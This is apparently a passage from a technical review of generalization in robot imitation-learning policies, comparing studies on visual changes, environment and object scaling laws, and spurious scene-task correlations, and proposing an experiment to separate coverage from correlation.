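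Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured how much individual visual changes reduce a real robot's performance in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. They trained Google's RT-1 design on over 115,000 demonstrations. RT-1 follows written instructions but isn't built on a vision-language model. The robot had to pick up one of six objects from a countertop. The researchers covered the countertop or the wall behind it with patterned paper, introduced new objects or coloured lights, or turned the robot's head, which holds the camera.

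| Condition | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.7 |
| New background | 88.9 |
| New lighting | 83.3 |
| New distracting objects | 80.6 |
| New table texture | 52.8 |
| New camera direction | 45.8 |

Each variant had only 12 trials, and each change had two or three variants, so the order of the milder changes is uncertain.

LIBERO-Plus later gave a similar ranking, with moved cameras doing the most damage and new backgrounds the least. But it counts tables, walls and floors together as background, so it can't show the large difference between surfaces that the earlier results showed. In those results, the same patterned paper had almost no effect on the wall but lowered performance by 39 points on the countertop. Xie and colleagues left out the arm's starting pose because users can usually fix it, but LIBERO-Plus found it almost as damaging as a moved camera.

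The two studies disagree about combined changes. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes did more damage than their separate effects would predict. In Xie and colleagues' simulated tests, 16 of 21 pairs were about as hard as the harder change alone. On the real robot, success was 50.0% with a new table texture and new distractors, close to the 52.8% with the new texture alone. If the two effects were independent, success would have been about 46%, but the test was too small to detect a difference of that size.

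Such a ranking also depends on the training data. In simulation, new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or distractors, the reverse of the real-robot result. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because their real recordings already contained many backgrounds. But every real recording used the same head direction, and changing it hurt performance the most. When they increased the number of simulated training environments from five to 100, the largest loss from any single change fell from 40 percentage points to under ten.

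Recordings of other tasks helped too. Only 35.2% of the real demonstrations came from the test setting, and the rest showed other skills in other places, such as opening a fridge. A policy trained without these other recordings did about as well in unchanged conditions but much worse under the visual changes. The researchers then compared policies trained on two datasets of equal size, one from the test setting alone and one that mixed in the other recordings. The mixed set had far fewer demonstrations of picking things up, yet the two policies did about equally well under most changes. The main exception was new distractors, where the policy trained on the mixed set succeeded 44.4% of the time and the other policy 75.0%.

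### A power law in environments and objects

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied how many environments and objects a policy needs. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with a portable hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. They trained a separate Diffusion Policy for each task, so the policies received no language instruction.

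The two main tasks were Pour Water, in which the robot picks up a bottle, tilts it over a mug and sets the bottle on a red coaster, and Mouse Arrangement, in which it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. Testers gave each step up to three points without knowing which policy they were watching, and the researchers rescaled the total so that a perfect score is 1.

They recorded three datasets per task: 32 objects in one environment, one object in 32 environments, and 32 environments with a different object in each. They then trained policies on increasingly large subsets of each dataset and tested them on objects or environments outside it. The table gives the Mouse Arrangement scores with all available demonstrations. The last column gives the scores from a power law fitted to the column before it.

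| Number in training | New objects | New environments | Both new | Both new, fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.13 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The law describes the gap between the score S and a perfect 1. If N is the number of environment-object pairs, a straight-line fit to the logarithms gives

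1 − S = 1.263 × N^(−0.683).

Each doubling of N multiplies the gap by 2^(−0.683) ≈ 0.62, so it removes about 38% of what is left. For a score of 0.99, the gap must be 0.01, which requires

N = (1.263 / 0.01)^(1/0.683) ≈ 1,190.

Lin and colleagues give 1,191 as their own estimate.

This number is very uncertain. It is 37 times the largest number Lin and colleagues tested, and it rests on six points that don't lie on a straight line. The law predicts an impossible negative score for one pair, scores that are too high for two to 16 pairs, and one that is too low for 32. The last doubling, from 16 to 32 pairs, removed 62% of the gap. If later doublings did the same, about 140 pairs would be enough. But some errors might remain however much data the policy has, which could put a score of 0.99 out of reach. Lin and colleagues left a term for such errors out of their equation because six points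 are too few to estimate it.

The researchers found no clear law relating performance to the number of demonstrations. With 16 environments and four objects in each, the Pour Water score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 400. It then stayed between 0.73 and 0.80, even with 6,400.

The benefit of variety is clearer when the total number of demonstrations is fixed. Policies trained on about 220 demonstrations of Mouse Arrangement scored 0.15 with two environment-object pairs, 0.62 with eight, and 0.82 with 16. The score fell to 0.70 with 32 pairs, which had only about seven demonstrations each.

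Varied data weren't enough without a suitable image encoder. On the same Pour Water recordings, a policy scored 0.90 when its encoder was pretrained and fully fine-tuned, 0.03 when the encoder started from random weights, and zero when the pretrained encoder stayed frozen.

Lin and colleagues recommend about 32 environments, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. They tested this on two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. The resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials with new objects in eight new environments.

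The recipe would be riskier for a policy that has to choose between tasks. If a developer recorded each task in its own set of environments, the policy could infer the task from the environment. Adding environments also leaves some correlations intact. In Pour Water, the coaster always stood about 10 cm to the right of the mug. A policy could learn to set the bottle down beside the mug without looking for the coaster, and its score wouldn't show this.

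### Training in up to 104 locations

Black and colleagues ran a similar experiment on π0.5, which does follow instructions. They trained each version first on data from other robots, then on recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. The number of training samples was the same for every version. They tested each version in mock homes that were absent from these data, where the robot had to put dishes in a sink, put items in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed.

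Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, the policy did about as well as a control policy that had trained on data from the test homes. For these four tasks, the unfamiliar home therefore no longer seemed to limit performance.

However, two other versions skipped the earlier training on other data, and both did significantly worse. One learned only from mobile-robot recordings in the 104 locations, and the other only from recordings in the test homes. So training on recordings from the test home isn't enough for the robot to perform well there. In separate tests of the full training mix, removing recordings of other robots also reduced performance. Removing web data made no significant difference to the household tasks, but it made the robot worse at picking out kinds of objects that weren't in its robot data.

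Black and colleagues also tested whether training in more locations made the robot better at choosing the requested object. They put five objects on a kitchen counter, with the requested one farthest away, so a robot that took the nearest would fail. A policy that couldn't interpret the instruction should choose correctly about 20% of the time. The robot chose correctly more often as the number of training locations increased, and it improved faster with familiar kinds of object than with new ones.

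Better grasping alone can't explain this improvement, because the measure records which object the robot selects. But each additional home adds new household items and makes any one kitchen a less reliable sign of which object to move, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped.

### Instructions that contradict the data

π0.7 is a newer model from the same company. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on a broader mix that includes failed robot attempts and videos of people. Its prompts can contain more than an instruction. They can state how fast and how well the robot should work, and they can include pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image-generating model produces.

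The researchers tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions. It followed considerably more instructions than π0.5 or the intermediate model π0.6. It was also better at unusual descriptions, such as "the object I would use to eat soup", whereas all three models did well with ordinary wording. Across the study, success was often above 90% on tasks from the training data and 60% to 80% on new tasks or tasks new to a particular robot. Success still fell under the shift, but it didn't collapse as it does for many policies on altered versions of LIBERO.

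In two further tests, the instruction went against a pattern in the training data. In the recordings of clearing a table, the robot put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the first test required the opposite. In other recordings, the robot moved food from the fridge to the microwave. The second test required the reverse, for which the researchers had collected no data. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors on both tests, though on the second it needed the generated pictures to succeed.

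These results show that a policy doesn't have to follow a strong correlation in its training data, even when the researchers recorded no examples that contradict it. π0.7 differs from the earlier models in its data, backbone, memory and prompts, so the results don't show why it did better. The pictures were important in the second test, which suggests that part of the gain came from showing the policy its goal in a form that is easier to use than words.

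Other real-robot tests from 2026 found much weaker instruction following. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, π0.5 mostly kept doing the old task. In tests by Tsagkas and colleagues, who had fine-tuned it on only a few demonstrations, it mostly kept using the old skill for each object. A broadly trained model can therefore still acquire strong habits from a narrow final dataset.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether variety helps when the amount of data is fixed. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. On short tasks for which they had collected no demonstrations, the version without the varied data did substantially worse. This supports the finding that variety matters more than volume. But varied recordings probably also show different tasks in similar scenes, so removing them could narrow the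 training data's coverage and strengthen the correlation between scene and task.

More data didn't always help. The researchers ranked their laundry-folding demonstrations by quality and speed and trained policies on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them. As poorer demonstrations were added, performance kept improving if the data had labels for speed and quality, but could fall if it didn't.

With a dataset this large, it is hard to be sure that a test task is absent from the training data. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may appear elsewhere in their data under another label or as part of another task, so some of the success on "unseen" tasks could come from unintended overlap.

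### π0 and ACT under the same changes

Varied early training may also protect a policy that later learns from a narrow dataset. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) compared π0 with ACT, a small imitation policy that takes no instructions and had no earlier robot training. Both learned four tasks separately from the same recordings on a real two-armed robot: wiping a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. They also tested OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, a diffusion-based policy for two-armed robots, each fine-tuned on all four tasks together.

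The table shows average success over the four tasks, rounded to whole percentages.

| Policy | Familiar objects and positions | Objects moved | New objects, moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72 | 67 | 59 |
| ACT | 48 | 18 | 6 |
| RDT-1B | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 | 7 | 6 |

Only the large differences here are reliable. The study describes 50 trials per condition, but some of its reported rates, such as 87%, are impossible with 50 trials.

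The dish task gives the fairest comparison because both policies started at about the same level, with 87% success for π0 and 86% for ACT. When the objects moved, π0 succeeded in 85% of trials and ACT in 36%. With new objects as well, the rates were 81% and 12%. Both policies learned from the same demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations can't explain this difference. π0's 10,000 hours of earlier robot data may explain it, but so may its much larger size and pretrained vision-language backbone.

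Earlier training on robot data is not enough. OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B had each trained on about a million robot recordings, yet they did poorly even under familiar conditions. When objects were moved, their grippers still went to roughly the right place in about 80% of trials but often missed the grasp by less than a centimetre, which is a failure of precision rather than a return to a memorised location.

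π0's tolerance of moved objects may seem to conflict with its behaviour on LIBERO-Object, where it almost always went to the requested item's old place. The training data probably explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues varied the objects' starting positions in their demonstrations, so the task didn't reveal exactly where each object would be. This also means that the "moved" condition was less unfamiliar than its name suggests.

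The amount of data did matter for the hardest task, folding shorts. No policy could do it after 100 demonstrations, but π0 succeeded in about half of the trials after 200. The levelling-off that Lin and colleagues found may therefore come later for difficult movements, as they expected.

### Separating coverage from correlation

Adding environments to the training data usually has two effects. A new kitchen widens coverage by adding another counter, different lighting and other objects. If the robot does familiar tasks there, the new data also weakens any correlation between those tasks and the kitchens already in the data. Better performance after adding kitchens could therefore come from either effect or both.

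Lin and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for coverage because each policy had only one task. A familiar background couldn't lead a policy to perform the wrong task, so that kind of shortcut can't explain why more environments helped. The policy could still have learned a false cue about how to move, such as a table edge that was usually close to the mouse.

For policies that choose between tasks, both explanations have some support. Extra camera views made MiniVLA worse when each task had its own view, but they accounted for most of π0.5's tolerance to moved cameras. SmolVLA still failed after training on 100,000 demonstrations with random object positions, so removing a correlation isn't always enough.

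A direct test would vary the number of environments and their correlation with the tasks separately. Suppose a robot learns four tasks from 400 demonstrations, 100 for each task. A developer could collect them in four ways:

| | Environment reveals the task | Environment is independent of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 environments | Each task in its own environment, 100 demonstrations there | Every task in all 4 environments, 25 demonstrations per combination |
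| 20 environments | Each task in its own 5 environments, 20 demonstrations in each | Every task in all 20 environments, 5 demonstrations per combination |

Moving down a column adds environments without changing how much information the environment gives about the task, which is two bits in the left column and none in the right. Moving right across a row removes the correlation between environment and task while keeping the same environments. The researchers would then test all four policies in new environments where every task is possible, and record separately which task the robot attempts and whether it completes that task.

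If coverage is the main problem, policies trained in 20 environments should outperform those trained in four in both columns. If shortcuts are the main problem, policies in the right column should attempt the correct task more often than those in the left. Extra environments should also help much less in the left column, because a new kitchen would still look more like one task's kitchens than another's.

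The datasets would still differ in coverage, because with four environments the left-hand one contains four combinations of task and environment, while the right-hand one contains 16. To remove this difference, the developer could record all 16 combinations in both datasets and change only their proportions. The balanced dataset would have 25 demonstrations of each combination. The skewed one would have 85 of each task in its main environment and five in each of the other three.

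Both datasets would have the same tasks, environments, combinations and total number of demonstrations. But in the skewed dataset, the environment would provide about 1.15 of the two bits needed to identify the task, compared with none in the balanced one. Five demonstrations may be too few for a robot to learn a combination, so a real study would probably need a larger dataset with the same proportions.
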